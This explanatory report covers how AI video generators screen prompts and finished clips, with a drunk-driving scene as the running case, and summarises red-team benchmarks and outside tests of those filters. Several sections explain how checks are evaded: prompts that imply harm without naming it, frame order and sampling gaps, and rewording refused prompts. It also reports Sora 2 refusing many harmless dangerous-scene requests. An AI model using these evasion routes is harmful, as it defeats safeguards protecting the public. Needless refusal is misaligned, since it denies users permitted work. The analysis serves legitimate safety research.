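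OpenAI at first blocked uploads of photorealistic people to Sora 2. By March 2026, it accepted them from users who declared that they had the consent of everyone shown, and it applied stricter guardrails to videos made from these uploads than to cameos. Google doesn't support uploading pictures of certain recognisable people to Gemini Omni Flash. To create a personal avatar, users have to record themselves speaking a series of numbers, as eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* reported. That makes it harder to build an avatar from old footage of someone else.

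### Generation and the output check

If the prompt and pictures pass, the model makes the video, which is the slow and expensive part. According to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, a request takes between 11 seconds and six minutes, with the longest waits at busy times. Refusing a request at the prompt check avoids spending that time and money on a video that would be blocked afterwards.

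Companies differ on whether they charge for blocked or failed generations. Google doesn't charge developers for a blocked Veo video, and Luma's users don't lose credits when a generation fails. Runway used to refund blocked generations but now charges developers the same as for successful ones. Blocked attempts can cause problems even when they're free. In a forum post, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a developer complained that blocked attempts were using up a small daily quota.

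The output check then examines the clip before the user gets it. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the software saves computation by checking only a sample. The original Sora's child-safety classifiers scanned two frames per second, and its filter for deceptive election content scanned one. Veo makes 24 frames per second, so at Sora's faster rate, a classifier would check 16 of the 192 frames in an eight-second clip of the drunk driver, and most of those would probably show a cheerful man at a steering wheel in the dark.

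Stills leave out speech and the order of events. For Sora 2, OpenAI also checked a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. If the driver says he has had eight beers, the transcript includes that even though no frame shows a drink. A transcript is much less useful if he only laughs and slurs.

OpenAI also gave Sora 2 what it called a safety-focused reasoning monitor, a model that could take in several kinds of media and that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies. An ordinary classifier gives a score straight away, whereas a reasoning model first works through the case in text. That should help when context determines whether a scene is acceptable, but it takes more computation. ROOST, which promotes shared tools for online safety, notes that such models can produce hundreds of intermediate tokens, or fragments of words, for each decision. This adds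 up on a busy service, and safety teams often pair reasoning models with faster classifiers.

Google's current video tools also filter both the prompt and the finished video. The filters for Gemini Omni Flash vary by region, so a drunk driving clip could pass in one country and not in another. Veo 3.1 sometimes blocks a video because of its sound. The error message quoted in the forum post lists safety filters or "other processing issues" as possible reasons and names no category. A developer whose drunk driving clip was blocked this way wouldn't know whether the driver's words were the problem or the software had failed.

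An output check is useful even when the user has asked for nothing wrong. In an example from Google's Veo report, a model asked for a video of a civil conflict could produce extreme gore that the user didn't want. The clip of the laughing driver could likewise end in a graphic crash. A gore filter might then block the clip because of the crash, without checking for drunk driving.

### Checking a video while someone watches it

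In September 2026, McDowell described how Runway had adapted its checks for the streaming models it was preparing. The system first checks the input, faster than it would for an ordinary clip. Once the stream starts, the system sends frames to a classifier and halts the stream if the classifier finds a problem. The review takes less than half a second on average, so a viewer may see forbidden material for less than a second.

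For speed, Runway uses a classifier called CoPE-B from the company Zentropi. It consists of Google's open model Gemma 4 and a small set of extra weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The whole model has 25.2 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one decision, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model while keeping the knowledge of a large one.

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* describes the version of the classifier that handles both text and images. A company supplies a written policy and the model returns a yes-or-no label, so the classifier needs no fixed list of harms. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on an earlier model with 9 billion parameters, describes training meant to teach the model to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. In tests on seven kinds of harm, that model was at least as accurate as leading models about a hundred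 times its size. In principle, Runway could start blocking drunk driving scenes by adding a sentence to a policy, without collecting thousands of examples and training a new classifier. It would be harder to word that sentence so that it blocks the comic clip but still allows the safety campaign.

Runway found in testing that the input check stopped the most problematic content. Borderline prompts got through more often and sometimes produced a glimpse of forbidden content, such as a bare breast, before the stream stopped. This method suits nudity because a single frame is enough to identify it.

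Drunk driving can take longer to recognise. Suppose a man finishes a bottle of whisky at a bar, walks across a car park and drives away. The frames in the bar and in the car are each harmless. Runway runs a final check on the whole video because frames that look fine separately may be a problem together. The user can't download or share the video until it passes. With live video, the user has already watched it by then, so the final check limits distribution more than viewing.

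### The feed, reports and human review

On a generator with its own social network, a clip can pass the output check and still be kept out of the public feed. OpenAI used stricter thresholds for Sora's public feed than for private videos, and it tried to keep the feed suitable for teenagers whatever the viewer's age. A user might therefore have been able to make the drunk driving clip and send it to a friend, even if the filter kept it out of the feed. Scanning clips a second time takes extra computing, but the company only has to do it for those that users post.

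Users could report videos, comments, profiles and messages, and a report can supply information that no automatic check has. For example, a friend of the Washington Post columnist would know that he had never been arrested, and the columnist would know whether he found the joke funny. But reports come after people have seen the clip, and many viewers won't report something that made them laugh.

OpenAI used automation and human reviewers to find patterns of misuse, remove videos and penalise users, who could respond to the decision. Reviewers can look at a caption, an account's history and the relationship between the people involved. They are slower and more expensive than software, and OpenAI concentrated them on the most serious harms, so a fictional drunk driver was unlikely to be a priority. In the first Sora card, OpenAI accepted that it wouldn't catch everything, arguing that it was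 neither practical nor advisable to prevent all content that is harmful only in some contexts. Its example was a protest scene, which is fine in a film but misleading if someone presents it as news.

### Watermarks and metadata

Companies also mark the clips they allow. A visible watermark is a logo or text on the picture. C2PA metadata is a signed record inside the file that identifies the tool that made the clip. Runway plans to attach this metadata to its real-time videos, as it does to its other output. Google's SynthID is a pattern in the video itself that viewers can't see but software can detect. People can check for it in the Gemini app, Google Search and Chrome.

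Visible watermarks are the easiest to notice and the most annoying to filmmakers. After artists objected to them, OpenAI let paying users of the first Sora download videos without a watermark, though the metadata remained. Sora 2 launched with a watermark on every video, but by March 2026 OpenAI promised only that "many outputs" would have one, which would include the creator's name. Metadata is less intrusive but easier to lose, because a screen recording creates a new file without it.

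These marks don't stop anyone from making or posting a clip. The software adds them to a drunk driving scene the same way it adds them to a harmless video.

### The accuracy figures companies publish

OpenAI published the most detailed figures. For Sora 2, it collected thousands of prompts from testers trying to get around the safeguards. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that didn't refuse, so there would be forbidden videos to detect, and then measured how well the safety system sorted the results. The figures for the first Sora come from smaller tests, with about 200 examples per category for nudity and about 500 artificial prompts for election deception. *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* (Ghadiyaram, 2024) gives overall figures for Runway's visual moderation system at the time.

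| System | Category | Forbidden material caught | Acceptable material allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (December 2024) | Nudity and suggestive content | 97.59% | Not given |
| Sora (December 2024) | Deceptive election content | 98.23% | Not given |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Adult sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
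| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Runway (October 2024) | All categories together | 88% | 97.2% |

A cautious threshold catches more forbidden videos but also blocks more acceptable ones, as the self-harm row shows. Sora 2 missed 3 in 1,000 forbidden self-harm videos, its lowest miss rate, but blocked 54 in 1,000 acceptable ones, its highest rate of wrongful blocks. For violence and gore, it missed 49 in 1,000 forbidden videos and blocked 30 in 1,000 acceptable ones. Testers designed the prompts to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often the system failed in ordinary use.

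In the nudity test for the first Sora, the prompt check alone caught 97.25 percent of forbidden examples. Adding the output check raised that to 97.59 percent, or about one more in every 300. Nudity is usually obvious from the prompt. The output check might matter more for scenes where the problem appears only in the finished video, but OpenAI published no comparable breakdown for those.

Runway's figures imply that about a fifth of what its system flagged was acceptable, even though the system wrongly flagged only 2.8 percent of acceptable material. Runway reported that the best outside service it tested did worse on every measure. Runway combined all categories in its figures, so they don't show whether the system was better at detecting nudity or violence.

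None of these figures covers dangerous or illegal conduct separately. OpenAI's testers tried to make Sora 2 produce "wrongdoing", and testers of the first Sora tried illegal content, but OpenAI left both out of its published results. A drunk driving clip would count towards the violence figure only if it included a violent crash, and even then the figure wouldn't show how the filter handled the drinking.

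Google reported that it tested Veo 3, with safety filters on, for child abuse, hate speech, harassment, misinformation, deepfakes, sexual content, and violence and gore, and fixed specific problems before launch. Its Veo 3 report gives no accuracy figures for any category of harmful content. In May 2026, Google DeepMind described filters and adversarial testing for Gemini Omni Flash, also without error rates. The company has since released a newer version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, whose entry in its *Model cards* is dated 5 November 2026.

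## Why can a drunk driving scene pass the checks?

The simplest reason a drunk driving scene can pass is that the company allows it, as Google, xAI and Runway probably do under their current rules. But even a company that tried to block every such scene would miss some. Researchers have documented most of the weaknesses behind these misses, but in tests on other subjects, so their effect on drunk driving scenes is mostly inferred from how the filters work.

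### Each object in the scene is innocent

A drunk driving scene may contain only a bottle, a driver and a road. All three can also appear in a lawful scene, such as a sober woman driving home with wine for dinner, so only the way they are combined shows an offence.

Some filters are poorly suited to finding combinations that span several frames. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes an output check for video models that the chipmaker NVIDIA built for robotics. The check works one frame at a time. Software converts each frame into numbers that summarise its content, and a small classifier uses them to label the frame safe or unsafe. One unsafe frame is enough to flag the whole video. Such a filter could learn to catch a man drinking whisky at the wheel, because a single frame can show both the drinking and the driving, but it would probably pass a man who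 only laughs at the wheel.

A video can look harmless when viewed without its prompt. For *SAFESORA* (2024), Dai, Chen and colleagues had paid annotators check each video together with its prompt for 12 kinds of harm, including crime, violence and drugs. The dataset has 14,711 prompts, a little under half of them from real users, and 57,333 videos that several models made from them. One video showed a man holding a syringe. He could have been a doctor, but the prompt asked for a man injecting drugs, so the researchers treated the pair as harmful. By the same reasoning, a video of a cheerful man driving at night depicts drunk driving if the prompt says he is drunk.

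Dai and colleagues then trained a moderation model on 23,580 of these pairs. The model received the prompt and eight frames from the video, and it agreed with human judgement 82.94 percent of the time. This method should work well when the prompt states that the driver is drunk, but it could also block a clip that no viewer would recognise as drunk driving without seeing the prompt.

### No camera shows blood alcohol

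Drunk driving laws usually depend on the driver's blood alcohol level, which a picture can't show. A limit of 0.05 percent means 0.05 grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. According to iRAP, a road-safety charity, most countries set the limit at either 0.05 or 0.08 percent, but some are much stricter. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of zero for Brazil, 0.02 percent for China and 0.03 percent for Japan. The European Transport Safety Council's table, *Blood Alcohol Content (BAC) Drink Driving Limits across Europe*, lists zero for the Czech Republic and the equivalent of 0.05 percent for Austria and Germany. Germany allows new drivers no alcohol at all.

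A clip of a man driving home after two beers could therefore show a crime in Prague but not in Vienna. The law can also change after the clip is made. In July 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry proposed cutting the alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.03 percent (Sun, 2026, *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*). The next month, Singapore passed a law lowering its limits (Tan and Sun, 2026, *New traffic laws for drink driving and road safety*).

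People are poor at judging intoxication by sight, even when it is part of their job. Smith and colleagues reviewed about 50 years of research, including several studies that used film. In 1988, Carroll and colleagues showed 32 alcohol and mental health counsellors videos of the same person at different stages of drinking. The counsellors judged the sober person to be intoxicated 38 percent of the time and the moderately drunk person to be sober 66 percent of the time. Nearly all of them recognised intoxication at a blood alcohol level of 0.15 percent, almost twice the usual American limit. In a 2001 study by Brick and Carpenter, police officers recognised intoxication at about that level in only 56 percent of cases.

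*Police Decision-Making in the Absence of Evidence-Based Guidelines* describes a similar exercise in Sweden, where 114 police officers and recruits rated filmed witnesses on a seven-point scale of intoxication. The average rating was 2.17 for the sober witness, 2.81 for the witness at 0.10 percent and 4.45 for the witness at 0.15 percent. The witness at 0.10 percent was over the legal driving limit in all the countries above but was rated only slightly higher than the sober one.

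Drunkenness is hard to judge even in person. In a 1997 study of American checkpoints by Wells and colleagues, police failed to detain more than 60 percent of drivers with a blood alcohol level above 0.08 percent. Drinkers often misjudge themselves too. In *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, a randomised trial with 90 social drinkers, between 39 and 53 percent exceeded a 0.05 percent limit while believing they could still legally drive.

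These studies are about real drinkers, who may be trying to seem sober. An invented driver has no blood alcohol, and a generator asked for "a drunk man" will probably make him sway and slur like a drunk in a film comedy. A classifier could learn to recognise this behaviour. Understated scenes and sober characters who seem drunk are harder to classify. Some neurological conditions look like intoxication, and Gentilello and colleagues found in 1999 that emergency staff were more likely to wrongly suspect patients of being drunk if they were young, male or dishevelled. A classifier trained on human labels could learn the same bias.

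### The offence may lie in the order of events

It is a crime to finish a bottle of whisky and then drive home, but not to do the same things in the opposite order. Clips of the two scenes could contain almost the same frames. A filter that scores each frame separately and blocks the clip when the highest score passes a threshold has to treat both clips alike, because rearranging frames doesn't change the highest score. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same holds for any check that ignores order, including one that averages information from the whole video.

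They also showed that the problem occurs in practice, though they tested an open-source imitation of a company's safeguards, not a commercial service. The imitation checked eight of the 97 frames in each clip, and harmful clips got past it even with unaltered benchmark prompts. Checking all 97 frames would have caught about a third of the clips that got through, but in the rest every frame passed.

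To find out whether people would object to such clips, Cao and colleagues showed each of 110 participants the material in only one form. Participants wanted to block 70.6 percent of the clips when they saw them in the right order, 59.8 percent when they saw eight still pictures from each clip, 16.0 percent when the frames were shuffled, and 9.8 percent when they saw a single frame. A company may therefore be able to recover much of the meaning from a handful of frames, as long as its software compares them in sequence.

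Software made for video doesn't necessarily take the order of frames into account. Cao and colleagues tested X-CLIP, a model that measures how well a video matches a text, on 168 real clips of people in action. Shuffling the frames changed the average score from 0.2429 to 0.2430. The researchers also built a detector that does consider order. Given a harmful clip and a shuffled one, it would score the harmful one higher about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That result is probably too favourable, because the model behind the detector had also helped choose the harmful clips. The researchers didn't measure how many innocent videos the detector would block.

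The order of events matters little for "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night", because the man is drunk from the first frame, but it matters for a clip that starts with the first drink. A prompt check has an advantage with that kind of clip, since a written description usually makes the order clear.

### Drunk driving may have no category of its own

Developers choosing which harms a classifier should detect tend to start with sexual content, child abuse, gore and hate. That order is reasonable, but it leaves fewer examples for learning to recognise ordinary crimes. In the SafeSora data, annotators marked 56.09 percent of the harmful videos as sexual (roughly 7,600 videos) and 2.23 percent as crime (roughly 300). Drunk driving would be at most a small part of those 300.

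*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video models for robotics, concludes that safeguards for video generators are far less developed than those for language models, and that existing safety tests cover a limited range of harms. Commercial moderation tools can also have gaps. In *SafeWatch* (2024), Chen, Pinto and colleagues compared several systems with their own video moderation model. They reported results for Microsoft's Azure moderation service on sexual content, abuse, violence and extremism, but none on illegal activities.

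Models that do have a category for illegal acts are often much worse at recognising those acts than at recognising sexual content. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised moderation models on AI-generated videos. The table gives the percentage of videos in each category that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Sexual content | Violence | Illegal acts | Safe videos |
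|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0 | 84.1 | 52.6 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.8 | 73.1 | 51.3 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 97.0 | 81.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 |
| SafeWatch | 88.0 | 71.1 | 23.1 | 90.8 |
| SafeLens | 92.3 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 79.5 |

If a model labels a robbery as violence, the test counts the wrong label as an error, but a real filter would still block the video. Drunk driving is less likely to be caught this way, because a scene without a crash has no violence in it.

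A broad category such as Google's "dangerous content" might or might not cover a drunk driving scene. To block such scenes reliably, a company would need to write a rule for them and test it with examples.

### A prompt can imply drunkenness without naming it

Writers often describe what a character does and let the audience draw the conclusion. A screenwriter might ask for a man who leaves a pub at closing time, drops his keys twice and drives away singing. Most readers would assume he is drunk, but the prompt contains no word for drunkenness, so a blocklist would have nothing to match.

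Cao and colleagues tested a keyword filter on prompts that describe harm indirectly, and it blocked only 4.0 percent of them. The researchers had chosen kinds of harm that people tend to describe in innocent words, so the figure doesn't represent ordinary requests, but it shows how little a blocklist catches when the obvious words are missing.

Software that rewrites prompts can also remove those words. In one SafeSora example, a language model changed a bathtub "full of blood" to one filled with a deep red liquid like cranberry juice. Annotators still labelled the resulting video violent. Such software could similarly describe a drunk driver as an unsteady man with flushed cheeks.

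A language model used as a prompt check should do better than a blocklist, but its classification of an ambiguous prompt would still be a guess. The man outside the pub could be a tired barman at the end of his shift, and blocking that prompt would block a lawful scene. People can write ambiguous prompts to get around a filter, but honest users also write them all the time.

### When two checks miss the same scene

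A second check may not catch most of what the first one misses. In an invented example, users send 1,000 drunk driving requests that a company has forbidden. The prompt check misses 20 percent of them, and the output check, tested on its own, misses 30 percent.

If the two checks' errors are independent, the output check misses its usual 30 percent of the 200 scenes that get past the prompt check, so 60 clips, or 6 percent of the original requests, pass both. If the checks tend to miss the same scenes, the output check could miss all 200, and 20 percent of requests would pass. The share can't go higher, because the prompt check has already stopped the other 800.

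A drunk driving scene can pass both the prompt check and the output check when they share a weakness. If neither has a category for drunk driving, the second check adds little. The same is true if the prompt only hints that the driver is drunk and the video is just as vague. Other errors are closer to independent. For example, the prompt check might miss an unusual slang word for "drunk", while the output check detects the driver drinking from a bottle at the wheel.

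In OpenAI's nudity test for the first Sora, the output check caught only about one in eight of the examples that the prompt check had missed, which fits the more pessimistic case. The test was so small that this figure may be based on very few examples.

Chance also affects the result, because a generator starts every clip from different random noise. For 32 percent of the harmful ideas that Cao and colleagues tested, one attempt produced a harmful clip that passed the check and another didn't. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, if developers receive fewer videos than they requested, a filter has blocked some of the output. One drunk driving clip that gets through, or one refusal, is therefore weak evidence of how a generator usually treats such scenes.

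### Models that judge the whole clip

Newer moderation models are meant to compare events across a whole video with a written policy. SafeWatch, an 8-billion-parameter model, first divides a video into events and takes a frame from each, because evenly spaced frames can miss a brief but important moment. It then checks the frames against each rule separately, so a rule's position in a long policy doesn't affect the result. Finally, it lists the rules the video breaks and explains why.

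SafeWatch would probably receive one frame of the man drinking whisky and one of him driving, which should be enough to connect the drinking to the driving. But a single frame from the drive can't show that the car is swerving.

Chen and colleagues built a collection of 2 million videos to train and test the model. It averaged 72.0 percent accuracy on generated videos, compared with 44.8 percent for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They also tested it with rules on subjects its training had not covered. On one of these, road accidents, it scored 78.5 percent and GPT-4o scored 67.3 percent. Accuracy on a new drunk driving rule might well be lower, since a crash is much easier to see than drunkenness.

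SafeLens is designed to save time by reasoning only about difficult videos. A small classifier makes a first judgement in about 0.04 seconds, and the system accepts it if the classifier's confidence is at least 90 percent. Otherwise, another model writes a caption for each sampled frame, and a model with 2 billion parameters reasons through the video, the captions and the classifier's scores. SafeLens takes an average of 1.76 seconds per video, which is short compared with generating a clip.

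SafeLens had the highest average accuracy in the test by Nahin and colleagues, at 76.7 percent, against 59.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Adding slower reasoning to its small classifier raised accuracy on misinformation from 52.0 to 76.4 percent. With the same addition, accuracy on illegal acts went from 73.1 to 70.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. More reasoning therefore may not improve the detection of drunk driving much.

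Results for the same model can also vary widely between tests. Chen and colleagues reported that SafeWatch correctly identified 76.2 percent of illegal acts in generated videos, but Nahin and colleagues measured 23.1 percent. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since SafeWatch can report several violations per video and the later test used a single label. Nahin and colleagues also found labelling errors in the SafeWatch collection, and they trained SafeLens on a filtered set of 48,000 videos, or 2.4 percent of the original.

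Whole-clip models help most when the meaning depends on how elements are combined or ordered, because they can connect a bottle in one scene to a car in the next. Written policies can cover drunk driving where no existing category does, provided the company writes the rule. Checking the prompt and the video together, as SafeSora's model does, helps when either one makes the drunkenness clear. None of these methods can measure a fictional driver's blood alcohol, so a workable rule would have to cover drivers who appear drunk, and the company would have to decide how much evidence is enough. If it counts laughter and a late hour as evidence, the filter will catch more scenes of drunk driving but also block more scenes of cheerful, sober drivers, and SafeLens already mislabels about one safe video in five.

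## How often do harmful requests get through in outside tests?

In outside tests, the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful video has ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Runway's Gen-3 model had both results in one 2024 test. It produced no pornography from the pornography prompts, but it showed a public figure without permission every time the testers asked for one. None of the published results is for drunk driving. The nearest category is illegal activities, where most models in the same test showed the crime between a third and a little over half of the time.

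### The first large benchmark

That test used *T2VSafetyBench*, a benchmark that Miao, Zhu and colleagues presented in 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with scoring rules that let testers compare models. This one sorts harmful videos into 14 categories. Most are familiar, such as violence, gore, discrimination, copyright infringement and misinformation. Three cover videos in which each frame looks harmless but the sequence doesn't. In one example, a billboard in Times Square shows the first half of an obscenity and then the second.

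The researchers gathered 5,151 prompts. Slightly over a third came from a collection of real users' video requests, and GPT-4 wrote a little under a third. The rest came from other collections and from automated methods for getting past filters. Because of the cost, and because some models blocked requests, they ran only 689 prompts, once each, on nine models. Sora wasn't yet open to the public, so they used two open-source alternatives. Sixty volunteers judged the videos, with at least three people watching each one. GPT-4o also judged them, using one frame per second. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each category that led to a video the volunteers judged unsafe.

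| Model | Illegal activities | Harmful sequence of actions | Pornography | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 29.4 | 51.2 |
| Runway Gen-3 | 48.0 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 70.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 50.5 |
| Kling | 38.0 | 40.0 | 4.7 | 27.2 |
| Ying | 50.0 | 58.2 | 5.9 | 41.3 |
| Vidu | 32.0 | 52.7 | 3.5 | 35.2 |
| Luma | 50.0 | 36.4 | 7.1 | 39.1 |
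| Open-Sora 1.1 | 56.0 | 67.3 | 44.7 | 61.9 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Six of the nine models let through less than 8 percent of requests for pornography, but each of those six let through at least 32 percent of requests for illegal activities. Their developers could evidently build an effective filter but had not built one for illegal activities.

Miao and colleagues counted any video "depicting illegal acts" as unsafe, and gave drug use, theft, kidnapping and murder as examples. Most companies' rules forbid promoting or teaching crime but don't forbid showing it, so many of these videos probably didn't break the tools' rules. One prompt, for example, asks for a farmer illegally growing poppies, a scene that could come from a documentary. A clip of a drunk driver would fit the benchmark's catch-all of "other criminal activities" and count as unsafe even on a tool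 whose rules allow it.

The differences between models in this category are also less reliable than they look. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests the category had about 50 prompts. If so, Kling's lead over Pika is only six videos.

Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest average by far, although it had no filter for sexual content. It often wasn't capable enough to generate the requested scene. Whatever its rules, a generator can't make a convincing drunk driving scene if it can't show a man swaying towards his car. Miao and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between usability and safety, and predicted that the risks would grow as models improved.

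### Hate, hoaxes and teenage accounts

By the autumn of 2025, weakness was no longer much of a safeguard, since Veo 3 and Sora 2 could produce realistic scenes with speech. Between August 11 and October 6, analysts at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, sent the same 50 prompts to four tools. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* gives the number that each one refused:

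| Tool | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Veo 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Hedra Character-3 | 2 | 48 |
| Sora 1 | 0 | 50 |

Some prompts named extremist groups or killers, and others used coded references. All four tools made a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a weather-control machine, an allusion to a conspiracy theory. Sora 2 refused to make one of a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood, which is recognisable as hateful without specialist knowledge, but the other three tools made it.

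An accepted prompt did not always produce the video that the analysts had described. Sora 1 made silent clips, so a prompt that relied on a spoken slogan lost much of its meaning. Sora 2's result may overstate how well it refuses hateful prompts, because ADL had shared some prompts with OpenAI after testing Sora 1 earlier in the year. Sora 2 refused several of them, which is a real improvement but doesn't show how it would have handled hateful prompts OpenAI hadn't seen.

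Hateful content breaks Google's written rules much more clearly than a laughing drunk driver does. If Veo 3 accepted 40 of these 50 prompts, it probably would have refused few ordinary drunk driving scenes.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested Sora 2 in October 2025 with 20 false claims that were then spreading online. Its analysts got videos for 11 of the claims (55 percent) on the first attempt, and for 16 (80 percent) after rewording refused prompts up to twice. The higher figure may be closer to what a determined user would experience, since people tend to try again when a prompt fails.

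The Ekō test from November 2025 came closest to drunk driving because it involved teenagers and intoxication. According to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*, Ekō's researchers opened four new Sora 2 accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14 and used simple prompts to make 22 harmful videos. Some showed teenagers smoking from bongs or using cocaine with friends, and others showed children with guns in school hallways.

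OpenAI had promised stricter thresholds for teenagers, so even a few such videos are a serious finding. But Ekō announced the number of harmful videos without the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. Getting 22 harmful videos from 25 prompts would be a far higher rate than getting 22 from 500. The researchers also reported that Sora sometimes portrayed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the prompt hadn't mentioned race. The prompt check couldn't have caught this stereotype because it wasn't in the prompts.

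### Newer tools and tests in 2026

The largest of the 2026 tests, *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), included Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's commercial generator. The test's 11,024 harmful requests fell into five categories of roughly equal size: violence and gore, sexual content, illegal activities, hate, and politically sensitive content. Every request combined at least two kinds of input from text, pictures, sound and video. A drunk driving request of this type might pair a photograph of a man at the wheel with a recording of him slurring his words.

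In 6,475 of the requests, the testers stated the harmful aim openly. These requests are the best guide to an ordinary user's experience. Seedance 2.0 produced the requested harmful content in 31.18 percent of them, or about 2,000 cases. In the rest, it either refused or returned a video without that content.

The testers sent the same kinds of request to three open models, which people can run outside a company's service. LTX-2 produced the harmful content in 96.22 percent of the openly harmful requests, daVinci-MagiHuman in 88.49 percent of those it could accept, and MiniMax-H3 in 82.06 percent. This supports half of the 2024 prediction. Generators can now make almost anything a user describes, but a company's safeguards can still stop a majority of openly harmful requests. Someone whose request Seedance refuses could use LTX-2 instead if they have a suitable computer.

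Across all 11,024 requests, including the disguised ones, Seedance's rate ranged from 5.54 to 65.87 percent depending on which kinds of input the testers combined. None of the requests was plain text, so the results don't directly cover someone who types "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night". The 31 percent figure combines all five categories, so the rate for illegal activities could be well above or below it.

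A second benchmark from 2026 does give separate scores for illegal activities, but for older tools. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired 392 starting pictures that should be harmless on their own with text prompts in ten categories. GPT-4o scored each video for how unsafe it was. On illegal activities, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo averaged 23.3, the first version of Kling 34.1 and CogVideoX, an open model, 56.4. These are scores out of 100, not the percentage of requests that got through.

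Runway's better score may partly reflect a failure to follow requests, as in 2024. The researchers measured how well each video matched its prompt, and on illegal activities Runway scored 45.0, against 65.0 for Kling. Runway also struggled to show a woman dancing on a road, which is not a crime.

#### Dangerous scenes that break no obvious rule

*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested video generators on scenes that are dangerous but, unlike drunk driving, not illegal. The researchers used accident reports and safety manuals to write 909 scenes in which a robot does something hazardous in a home, laboratory or factory, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. They were testing whether video models could predict accidents, not whether filters worked, but they also recorded refusals.

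Sora 2 refused 42.0 percent of 12,538 requests, while Veo 3.1 refused 2.1 percent of 7,428. Both tools started from the same pictures and instructions, though the researchers reworded the text of 214 scenes to get them past Sora 2. Few of the scenes would break a content rule, so a refusal was probably a mistake. The low rate for Veo, which is still available, suggests that it rarely refuses a scene because of physical danger. Drunk driving differs from a clumsy robot's actions in several ways, including being a crime, but the result is consistent with the reading of Google's rules under which a drunk driving scene is probably allowed.

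The instructions described the risky action but not its result, which the models usually left out too. The researchers made eight videos of every scene with each tool and picked the best. Veo 3.1 still showed the complete accident, from the starting conditions to a result of the right severity, in only 13.3 percent of scenes. Sora 2 did so in 7.37 percent, and the four other models never did. In a typical failure, the frozen food went into the oil and cooking continued as normal.

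If generators handle driving scenes the way they handle kitchen scenes, a prompt for a drunk driver will usually produce one who gets home safely, unless the prompt mentions a crash. Such a clip would leave out the danger even if nobody intended it as promotion, and an output check for blood or wreckage would find neither.

#### How much the wording matters

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (November 2026), Cao, Ding and colleagues used a language model to refuse unsafe prompts for an open research generator. It blocked 366 of 374 prompts that stated the harm (97.9 percent) and none of 225 ordinary prompts. It blocked only about 22 percent of harmful prompts that never named the harm, and 20.8 percent of harmless prompts on risky subjects, so it was hardly better than chance at telling the two apart.

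The running example belongs in the first group because it contains the word "drunk", and this kind of filter would probably catch it if told to refuse drunk driving. A prompt about a man who drops his keys outside a pub and drives off singing belongs in the second group. A tester could therefore report a very high or very low success rate for the same filter by choosing only one style of prompt.

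The generator sometimes added harmful content that nobody had requested. The researchers' automatic judge found harmful content in 23.8 percent of the videos made from the harmless requests on risky subjects. It also flagged 2.7 percent of ordinary footage, which the researchers took as its false alarm rate.

#### Grok

More of the public evidence on Grok comes from how people used it than from controlled tests. Common Sense Media (2026) assessed the chatbot in January, including its image and video generation, and found weak guardrails and frequent sexual and violent material. By early January, requests for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images on X averaged nearly 6,700 an hour, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*.

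That number measures demand for still images and can't be turned into a pass rate for video, but it shows the scale on which a permissive tool can cause harm. A filter that stops 99 percent of 6,700 requests an hour still lets 67 through. A similar estimate for drunk driving would require knowing how often people ask for such scenes, and only the companies have those records.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

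ADL counted refusals, while Jiang and colleagues counted videos that showed the intended harm. Seedance's 31 percent in the Jiang test and Sora 2's 40 percent in the ADL test therefore don't show that Seedance is safer.

Suppose a tester sends 100 forbidden requests to one generator. It refuses 40, returns harmless videos for 25 and returns harmful videos for 35. Each of the following figures is correct:

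| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that the tool did not refuse | 60% |
| Requests that led to a harmful video | 35% |
| Returned videos that were harmful | 58% |

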